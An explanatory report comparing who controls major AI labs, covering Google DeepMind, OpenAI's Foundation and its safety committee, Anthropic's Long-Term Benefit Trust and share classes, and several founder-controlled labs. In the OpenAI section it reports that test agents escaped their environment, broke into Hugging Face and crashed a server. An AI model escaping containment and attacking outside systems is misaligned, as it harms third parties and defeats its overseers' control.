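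Google has since integrated DeepMind more closely into the company. In 2023 it merged the lab with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, to form Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the lab's chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the lab as a senior vice president and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He oversees the Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app, according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026).

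Three DeepMind engineers said the lab was losing some of its independence, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson replied that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

Google then moved about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Their work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which retells another Wall Street Journal report, adds that some of the staff feared losing access to the developers of Gemini.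 Several asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on safety. That may happen, and many other people at Google work on safety. But lobbyists care how test results will look to legislators, and a tester who reports to the same executives as the lobbyists may find it harder to deliver bad news.

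Decisions on safety and release at DeepMind now fall under a reporting line that runs from Kavukcuoglu to Pichai and then to Alphabet's board. DeepMind also has a council for extreme risks and a Responsibility and Safety Council, which could recommend whether to go ahead with a model when DeepMind described it in 2023. Both councils are internal, so Google's management can reorganise them as it likes. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have power over the board through their shares, which carried just over half of Alphabet's votes in 2025. DeepMind therefore answers to Google's founders, whose votes are secure, rather than to its own founders. Brin takes an active interest in the lab and has worked to motivate its staff, according to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026).

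Those votes do not seem to remove commercial pressure. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to co-found a public benefit corporation called Discovery Loop. According to Nolan, Dean said that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that aren't purely in the company's financial interest. Dean would have had less reason to leave if two founders' majority of the votes were enough to shield a lab from the stock market.

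Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. In April 2026, according to Nolan, it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

### Who controls five other labs

| Company | Who is in control | What is public about ownership and votes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% of the votes in 2025 |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | Roughly 80% of SpaceX's votes before it listed in 2026 |
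| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, its chief executive | No figures |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, its chief executive | No percentages, but Murati can reportedly outvote the rest of the board |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | About 84% of the shares in early 2025 |

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC. On paper this was stricter than Delaware's form. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reports that xAI had to let an outsider assess its impact on society every year and publish a report. In May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI and accusing it of abandoning its mission, xAI gave up the status in a filing with Nevada's secretary of state. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts that the public found out more than a year later, when CNBC discovered the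 filing. In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI.

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, announced in 2024 that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that its work would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". This might work while the investors' money lasts. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company in 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion, and Sutskever turned it down. That fits the theory that a founder can refuse money, although he may have just wanted to remain independent. The company's leaders could also change their minds at any time and start selling products.

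Murati's Thinking Machines Lab is a PBC, but the balancing duty falls on a board that Murati appears to control. According to press reports from 2025, Murati has one more vote on the board than all the other directors combined, which Delaware law allows a charter to provide. On a board of five, Murati would have five votes and the others four between them, so investors could fill every other seat and still be outvoted. In one respect this is a stronger position than Zuckerberg's, since Meta's directors can outvote him before he replaces them.

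DeepSeek, in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, makes some of China's best-known open models. Its founder, Liang, had made a fortune from the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for the lab, so at first he needed no outside investors. He faces a government check that the American founders mostly don't. A Chinese company must pass a security assessment before it offers a chatbot to the public, so officials can hold up a release that Liang wants. But they don't serve as mission guardians, because they use this power for the government's purposes, including censoring political speech.

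### A parent company that sets the direction

The management of Microsoft, a parent company without a controlling founder, has tried to set a direction for its AI in writing. The work began under Suleyman, who helped sell DeepMind to Google in 2014 and joined Microsoft in 2024. In November 2025 he published *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* and announced a team to build such a system. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs "would just be a crazy suicide mission". A month later he promised to stop developing any system that might "run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025).

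In September 2026 Microsoft followed this with a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around a rule to finish it. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

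These rules are much more specific than "benefit humanity". Engineers can give a model a task it can only complete by breaking a rule, and count how often it follows the rule instead. The rules could also cost Microsoft money, because some customers will prefer a model that completes the task anyway.

But the code governs the models' behavior, and Microsoft's managers wrote it and can rewrite it. If the rule about failing tasks reduces sales, the managers responsible for those sales will decide whether to keep it. Microsoft's shareholders could elect a board that replaces those managers, which Meta's outside shareholders cannot do. But they would be more likely to do so because of poor profits than because of a weakened code.

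### How to tell whether anything constrains them

An outsider can start by checking the charter and the list of large shareholders to see whether anyone could remove the person in charge against that person's will. At Meta, nobody can. At a lab inside a larger company, the parent's chief executive can remove the lab's head, so the outsider also has to check whether anyone could remove the chief executive. If a private company won't disclose who holds its votes, it is safest to assume that the founder does.

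A constraint is also more credible if removing it requires the consent of someone who doesn't work for the founder, or at least prompt public notice. xAI's status as a benefit corporation came with an outside assessment and an annual report, but the company could give up that status, and when it did, the public didn't notice for over a year. DeepMind's ethics board could have been dissolved without anyone outside the company knowing.

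The important facts inside the company are who the safety testers report to and whether they can delay a launch or only advise against it. Companies rarely publish this, but news of reorganisations like Google's tends to leak.

The most convincing evidence that someone can overrule a founder would be a case in which the founder wanted to release something profitable and someone else stopped it. A founder who voluntarily delays a model may deserve credit, but the delay doesn't show that anyone could have forced it. No case of a founder being overruled in this way seems to be public at Meta or xAI. It might have happened privately, though a company that wants people to trust it has good reason to disclose it.

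Without formal checks, founders and parent companies are constrained mostly by pressure from shareholders and staff. Shareholders of a listed parent can put proposals to a vote, but a founder with a majority of the votes can defeat them alone. Staff have more leverage, because the best researchers can easily find work elsewhere. More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider the Pentagon deal. Nolan reported that at least one member of DeepMind's safety team resigned over the deal and that a group in London launched a union drive. By August 2026 Google had declined to recognise the union voluntarily but had offered talks through Britain's conciliation service, and the Pentagon deal was still in place.

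## Leaving control with a nonprofit: OpenAI

Among the companies that build the most capable AI models, only OpenAI is controlled by a charity. The present arrangement came about after OpenAI's leaders tried to end the nonprofit's control in 2024 and two attorneys general pressed them to keep it.

### Ten years of restructuring

OpenAI's founders registered it in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In a letter to staff (OpenAI, 2025), Altman recalled that the founders had not thought about products or a business model, let alone needing hundreds of billions of dollars for computing.

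The nonprofit directly managed the for-profit subsidiary it created in 2019 and stood to receive any profit above the cap on investors' returns, but it almost stopped making grants. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. OpenAI's tax return for 2024 lists about $7.6 million in grants.

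In September 2024 the press reported that Altman planned to remove the nonprofit board's control. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on October 9. Under the plan OpenAI published in December, a public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have kept some shares but had no more power than any other minority shareholder. OpenAI argued that it had to restructure to raise enough capital, and that a successful company would leave the nonprofit better funded, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

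On April 9, 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Not For Private Gain, whose organizers include a former OpenAI employee, sent an open letter that month. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, was already suing the company. OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, dated May 15, 2025, that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions".

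By then OpenAI had given up the most disputed part of the plan. On May 5 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control and become a large shareholder. The company credited the decision to talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Jennings's office described the same talks as "engagement and prompting". Altman still wanted ordinary shares without a cap on returns. He wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not when there were many strong competitors.

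The parties then negotiated for almost six months, and OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with what came before:

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's control | It managed the business | Only a minority shareholder's powers | It appoints directors, can remove them, and has a veto on safety and security |
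| Mission and profit | The mission came first | Directors would at best have balanced the two | Only the mission counts on safety and security; otherwise directors balance the two |
| The nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of the equity, and all profit above the cap | Reportedly shares worth about $30 billion | 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special right |

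The nonprofit seems to have gained a lot from the delay. In January 2025, $30 billion was between 9% and 19% of OpenAI, depending on the valuation. The company was worth about $500 billion in October, so the same percentages would then have been worth between $45 billion and $95 billion. The nonprofit got $130 billion, so at least $35 billion of that came from a larger share rather than from growth in OpenAI's value.

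But the nonprofit also gave up its claim on the largest profits. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left it with more than half of the company, according to Transformer. Jennings hired a financial adviser, Moelis, to analyze the deal, and Bonta relied on assurances that the terms were fair. Outsiders can't calculate a fair price themselves, because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the old caps or the full terms of the warrant.

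### What the Foundation holds

The Foundation's power comes from a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. It would keep this right even if it sold all its ordinary shares, which make up 26% of the company.

The Foundation can remove directors too, but so can the shareholders, by a two-thirds vote. If each ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the other shareholders need 66.7 of the remaining 74 points:

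66.7 ÷ 74 ≈ 90%

Microsoft held a stake of about 27% when the deal closed, so it could block any vote to remove a director by not voting. Shareholders other than the Foundation also can't remove more than a third of the board in twelve months, and the Foundation fills the empty seats. Investors could therefore remove a director who had cost them a lot of money, but they could not choose the replacement.

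The company needs the Foundation's written approval for some major decisions, including changing its mission, selling the company or its main assets, issuing more Class N shares and, except in some acquisitions, creating other shares that vote on directors.

The warrant entitles the Foundation to further shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and to more of them the further the price exceeds that level, according to OpenAI. A tenfold rise in 15 years equals about 16.6% a year. On its tax return, the Foundation valued its equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

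Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better. A two-month delay in 2026 would probably have little effect on the share price in 2040, unless reaching some capability first turns out to be decisive. The Foundation's ordinary shares seem to be a more immediate incentive to avoid delay, since their value can change as soon as the company announces one.

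The Foundation has eleven directors, and nine of them also sit on the company's board. OpenAI says it chose this overlap "to avoid fragmented governance". The other two are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026.

If the Foundation decides by simple majority, it would need six votes to remove one of the company's directors. Kolter and Christiano could supply two, and the other four would have to come from people who serve with that director on the company's board.

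### What the attorneys general required

California's terms are in a signed agreement, the state Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware Attorney General Jennings issued a separate Statement of No Objection with very similar terms, listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The company's certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security matters, and not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". On everything else, including prices, lobbying and executive pay, directors have the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's board.

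The Safety and Security Committee must remain a committee of the Foundation. It oversees how the company develops and deploys models, and it can require extra safeguards or halt a release even when a model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Both states gave OpenAI a year to have a second Foundation director with no seat on the company's board.

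Most of the company's directors must be independent, which excludes employees and managers. It also excludes anyone with a relationship that could compromise their judgment, but the company's own board decides whether a director has one. Directors who sit on both the company's and the nonprofit's boards must attend yearly training on the two sets of duties.

A less noticed term requires the company to give the Foundation, without charge, the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board makes the final decision.

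For California's benefit, the company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year. Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. The Foundation must give at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a reduction in the rights of its Class N shares or a move of either headquarters out of California. Bonta can hire experts to examine these changes at the Foundation's expense.

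The Foundation's board may give up its Class N shares, and with them its control, without an attorney general's consent. The agreement requires only notice, so an attorney general who objected would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

### What happens if OpenAI breaks the terms

The California agreement sets no fines. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where Bonta could ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without his consent. His decision not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his other rights. If OpenAI turned out to have hidden something important, he could in principle challenge the restructuring itself, though a judge would hesitate to undo a deal that investors have since relied on.

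Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She can sue the Foundation's directors if they neglect the mission or act disloyally, and she told the press that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

An attorney general's powers over the company work mostly through the Foundation. Not For Private Gain argues that an attorney general could step in if the Foundation kept directors who undermined the mission, or if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. That seems right, but the business judgment rule would make such a case hard to win.

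OpenAI must tell California in advance about changes to its structure, but not about a particular release. The attorney general might therefore learn of a reckless release from the news. The attorney general could still investigate and sue, but people would already be using the model.

### How real the control is

In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". Judged by formal powers, he has a good case. At Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind, nobody outside the company's hierarchy has a comparable right to stop a release for the sake of the mission. The Foundation can also replace OpenAI's entire board, and shareholders cannot take away that right without the Foundation's approval.

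Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called this control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). That was slightly too strong even then, since the nonprofit's board had fired Altman in November 2023, although he returned within days.

Kolter gave better evidence in May 2026, when he testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. At other times, its requests for more data had held up a release. He also said that nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain's summary of the testimony.

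So the committee has some influence over releases. But the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. Managers may not have pushed back because they accept the committee's authority, or because the delays were too minor to bother anyone. The committee's power would be much clearer if it had stopped a release that managers badly wanted.

#### The same people on both boards

The most common criticism of OpenAI's structure is that the Foundation's directors supervise themselves. Transformer added that the directors largely defer to Altman. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment of the deal's first year by campaigners, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

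The overlap between the company's board and the Foundation's matters less for safety decisions than for others. When the company's directors consider a dangerous model, they must think only of the mission, which is also their duty as directors of the Foundation. Their duties differ on other subjects, such as whether to lobby against a safety law, how fast to grow or whether to replace the chief executive. On those, the same person has to balance profit against the mission as a director of the company but put the mission first as a director of the Foundation.

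This defense depends on what counts as "safety and security". The phrase may or may not cover a contract with the Pentagon, or a decision to train a model in a way that makes its reasoning harder for people to monitor. OpenAI has published neither its interpretation of the phrase nor the contract with the committee. The committee's detailed powers come from a board resolution of September 2024, which is also secret.

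Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal to the company, their power over board seats mainly protects them and the managers from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Musk. It is hard to design a right that protects a mission from investors without also protecting managers from them.

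Some directors also have business ties. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Taylor's company Sierra is an OpenAI partner. Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, hold shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the deal with the states, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. These ties make it awkward that the company's board judges its own members' independence, though they don't prove that anyone has acted improperly, and experienced executives usually have some.

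#### Nobody outside votes

Neither investors nor the public elect the Foundation's directors. The arrangement is meant to exclude investors, but excluding the public is harder to defend because the Foundation acts in its name. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) found that other charities had similar worries about the Foundation's independence and accountability. OpenAI did not reply when the news site CalMatters asked what would preserve that independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

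The public has a very indirect say, since voters in California and Delaware elect their attorneys general. But those voters choose them for many reasons besides OpenAI, and people in the other 48 states and the rest of the world have no vote.

#### The missing word

Critics also noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. In its tax return for 2023, OpenAI described a mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", but in its return for 2024 it said only that AGI should benefit all of humanity.

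This probably has little legal effect. The directors' duties depend on the certificates of incorporation, and under the California agreement the mission in the nonprofit's certificate stayed the same through the restructuring. Delaware's summary of that mission includes "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. The company also agreed to keep publishing the 2018 OpenAI Charter, which includes long-term safety among its principles.

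The campaigners have a stronger argument about staff. They count four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years. Some of that work may have continued elsewhere in the company, but moving or losing safety staff is more likely to affect a model than the wording of a tax return is.

#### The hacking incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its tests of hacking ability. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

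The Safety and Security Committee's best-known power, halting a release, was no use here because the models had not been released. But the committee is also supposed to oversee development, and its approval right covers the company's actions on safety and security in general, which surely include the decision to continue those tests.

The public does not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. If nobody did, the company's reporting failed, but if the committee knew and let the tests continue, its judgment was at fault. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation, and Bonta's office has announced its own.

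The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to oversee the company. The Foundation also had no chief executive as of early September. When a lawyer at the Musk trial asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, he replied that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety".

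The Foundation could fairly easily get the committee staff to read test logs and check what managers tell it. Under the resources term, the Foundation can ask for staff at the company's expense, and its own board settles any dispute over what it needs. If the committee still has nobody to do this work, the Foundation's directors have chosen to leave it that way. Employees on loan from the company may be reluctant to criticise their future bosses, so the committee would also want some staff of its own.

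#### A new director with a low opinion of the odds

Christiano's appointment is the best sign so far that the Foundation takes its oversight seriously. He used to work on AI safety at OpenAI, and he sits on the committee but not on the company's board. In 2025, Not For Private Gain called for a new, independent director with relevant expertise, and he fits that description well.

In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He added that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behavior and results they can verify.

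*OpenAI Report Card* describes the appointment as public relations, since it came about six weeks before the deadline and shortly after the hacking incident. The timing looks convenient, but a company that wanted a director who wouldn't challenge it could have found someone less worried about AI risk. Christiano has only one of eleven board votes, but he will probably have more influence on the committee, where he can ask technical questions that other directors might not think of.

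### What the Foundation has spent

The Foundation had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. After the October restructuring, it ended the year with about $167 billion in assets on paper, making it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the *New York Times*.

Taylor announced that the Foundation would begin by committing $25 billion to health and curing diseases, and to "AI resilience". The latter means technical work to reduce AI's risks, somewhat as the cybersecurity industry does for the internet. He gave no deadline for spending the money.

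The Foundation's grants in 2025 came to about $41 million. Nearly all of that was a $40.5 million program for 208 American community groups. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) describes the program as funding work such as AI literacy and technology training for young people. In March 2026 the Foundation said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. It also made its first full-time hires, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba moved to the Foundation to run the resilience program.

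By early December, the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). If all the approved grants count towards the $25 billion the Foundation pledged, they make up 4% of it. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would need 25 years to fulfil the pledge.

American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it has a different legal status, but 5% of its $167 billion in assets would be more than $8 billion. Not For Private Gain calls the slow pace odd because Altman has said that OpenAI may have AGI internally by the end of 2026. If he is right, money for AI resilience is worth far more now than in 2040.

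The Foundation has a reasonable excuse, because its wealth is almost all in shares of an unlisted company, and a new organisation can waste a lot of money if it makes grants before it has people to judge the applications. Going from $41 million to $1 billion in a year is quick for a philanthropy.

It also need not worry much that selling shares would cost it control. At the $852 billion valuation that CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported in June 2026, raising the whole $25 billion would take about 3% of the company. If the Foundation went from 26% to 23%, the other shareholders would need about 87% of their votes to remove a director, instead of 90%, and the Foundation would still appoint the replacement. (Newer investors will have diluted these percentages somewhat.)

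Some of the Foundation's money may not go to charity in any useful sense. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft seem to have paid for their memberships with company money. If the Foundation pays for things that OpenAI would otherwise have bought itself, that spending subsidizes the company's other shareholders. The resilience program has a related problem, because the best research on AI risks may well embarrass OpenAI.

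### The planned stock market listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). The company said at the time that it had not decided when to list, according to Inside Philanthropy, and the press has since reported that it may list in 2027. Altman had said on the day of the restructuring that OpenAI would probably need to list to raise enough money.

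Under the present terms, people who buy OpenAI's shares on the stock market will have no say in who joins the board. A listing doesn't by itself require the Foundation to give up anything, and it would probably not trigger the 21 days' notice to California unless it changed the rights of the Class N shares. But bankers or large investors may ask for changes, and the Foundation's board can agree to them. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract will remain in force after the listing.

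The directors may have to consider those requests at a difficult time. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, unchanged from two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was running almost 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes. Delaying a model would be unwelcome in the months before a share sale, and nine of the eleven people who could insist on a delay are also responsible for the sale.

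A listing would also force OpenAI to disclose more. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must describe its share classes, largest holders and significant dealings with its directors and executives. Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which reviews these filings, to look closely at Altman's business interests before the offering. The prospectus should also give outsiders their first detailed look at the terms of the Foundation's warrant.

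## Giving an independent trust a majority of the board: Anthropic

Anthropic's founders set up an outside trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, instead of putting a charity above the company. They gave the trust a class of share that carries power over board seats and almost nothing else, and it can elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. Since the company's stock market listing in November 2026, the seven co-founders have held a majority of the votes on most other matters, and with the help of staff they can also challenge the trust's choices.

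### The design of 2023

Anthropic's agreements with its first investors in 2021, soon after the company was founded, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, the company asked lawyers and law professors to look for weaknesses in the plan, and the committee became a trust.

Anthropic defended the trust by arguing that AI's effects on outsiders, which economists call externalities, might be larger than any before. Customers who dislike the company's terms can bargain or go elsewhere, but someone harmed by an attack that AI made easier has no contract with the company and nothing to bargain with. The larger these effects are, the less outsiders can rely on a board that answers only to shareholders.

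The company also noted that directors usually answer to shareholders through elections, lawsuits and pay in stock. The trust changes only the elections, so a director it elects may still have a financial stake in the share price, and the public still can't sue directors.

John Morley, a Yale law professor who helped design the trust, and two of Anthropic's outside lawyers described how it works in a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. At first the trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The board has since grown to seven. Anthropic said it was going slowly because it wanted a chance to correct mistakes in an untested structure, and because it thought a young company works best without too many people to consult. It called the trust an experiment and was not ready to recommend it to anyone else.

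The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances its stockholders' financial interests against its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic already has this balancing duty as a public benefit corporation. The trustees therefore have to consider stockholders' interests, whereas OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' interests when they decide on safety.

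A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could take the trustees to court. Under the 2023 agreement, Anthropic can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The trust is meant to benefit humanity, but no one has a clear right to challenge the trustees on humanity's behalf if they neglect their duties.

### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, who ran the research institute RAND; Kanika Bahl of the global health charity Evidence Action; Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Zach Robinson, who ran the charity group Effective Ventures; and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Matheny left within months to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 for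 a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

Only Shah, who chairs the trust, remains from that group. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists the others as of October 2026:

- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis.
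- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who helped to discover that the expansion of the universe is speeding up.

The fifth seat was vacant.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Before they appoint anyone, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Morley and the lawyers presented the short terms as a way to make trustees face regular review by their peers. Short terms also make it easy to let a difficult colleague go quietly when the year ends.

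The vacancy shows how close the trust and the company can become. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust. In August he left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he went easy on the company as a trustee, and a company would naturally want to hire someone it had come to trust. But trustees own no stake in Anthropic so that they can judge it without regard to personal gain, and the prospect of a senior job there weakens that protection.

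### What they may know and what they may not do

Trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse for certain reasons, such as to protect a customer's confidential information or because the request would cost far more than it could be worth to the trust. This is a decent formal right, but its value depends on trustees with other full-time jobs knowing what to ask for.

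*Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by a writer who posts as loops, says Anthropic must notify the trust before, for example, it hands a sufficiently capable model to someone else or most of its shares are transferred. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the trust can block important decisions. But the design Anthropic published in 2023 gives the trust only a right to notice, so trustees who object have to act through the directors they elect.

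Trustees are not allowed to manage the company or set its strategy, which are the board's job. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or "ordinary commercial strategy", and that the trust should focus mainly on extreme events. But a clearly commercial decision, such as delaying a model by two months, might also prevent a catastrophe.

Suppose the trustees want those two months of testing and the chief executive does not. The trustees can't order the delay, but they can ask for the test results and tell the board what they think of them. If the board still wants to release the model, the trustees need to change some directors' minds, and four of the seven directors serve only as long as the trust wants them to. Four votes are enough to order the delay or replace the chief executive. If those directors also refuse, the trustees can remove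 them and elect others. But new directors would want time to study the problem, and by then the model might already have millions of users.

OpenAI's arrangement is quicker because a committee of its Foundation can halt a release directly. Anthropic's trust is better suited to influencing the company slowly, by choosing directors who will take the tests seriously without being threatened.

### Five classes of share

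Anthropic's preliminary prospectus of October 2026 described its structure as "novel", which is fair. Most companies with unequal votes manage with two classes of share. Lichtenberg set out how Anthropic's five would work after the listing, and the exhibits filed with the prospectus add some detail:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | When the vote changes or ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, but never with more than 49.9% of the votes in total | No special condition |
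| N | Mainly business partners, plus Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Becomes Class A when sold to an unrelated buyer |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most directors | No expiry date |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | Lapses once fewer than three founders have been members of that company for 90 days |
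| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | The holder loses it by joining a competitor |

The Public Benefit Fund is separate from the trust. It consists of about 5% of the company's shares, which Anthropic intends to give away. These shares are Class N, so the fund has no influence over the board.

Class E, like Classes T and F, carries no claim on the profit.

### Who elects the seven directors

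Until the listing, three groups chose the board. Loops worked out who had elected whom, partly by elimination, since the announcement of one director's appointment did not mention who had made it. The listing then merged two of the groups:

| Seat, and who held it in October 2026 | Who elected it before the listing | Who elects it now |
|---|---|---|
| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | The trust | The trust |
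| Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official | The trust | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis | The trust | The trust |
| Vacant | The trust | The trust |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Common shareholders | Class F and Class A together |
| Daniela Amodei, president and chair of the board | Common shareholders | Class F and Class A together |
| Yasmin Razavi | Holders of voting preferred shares | Class F and Class A together |

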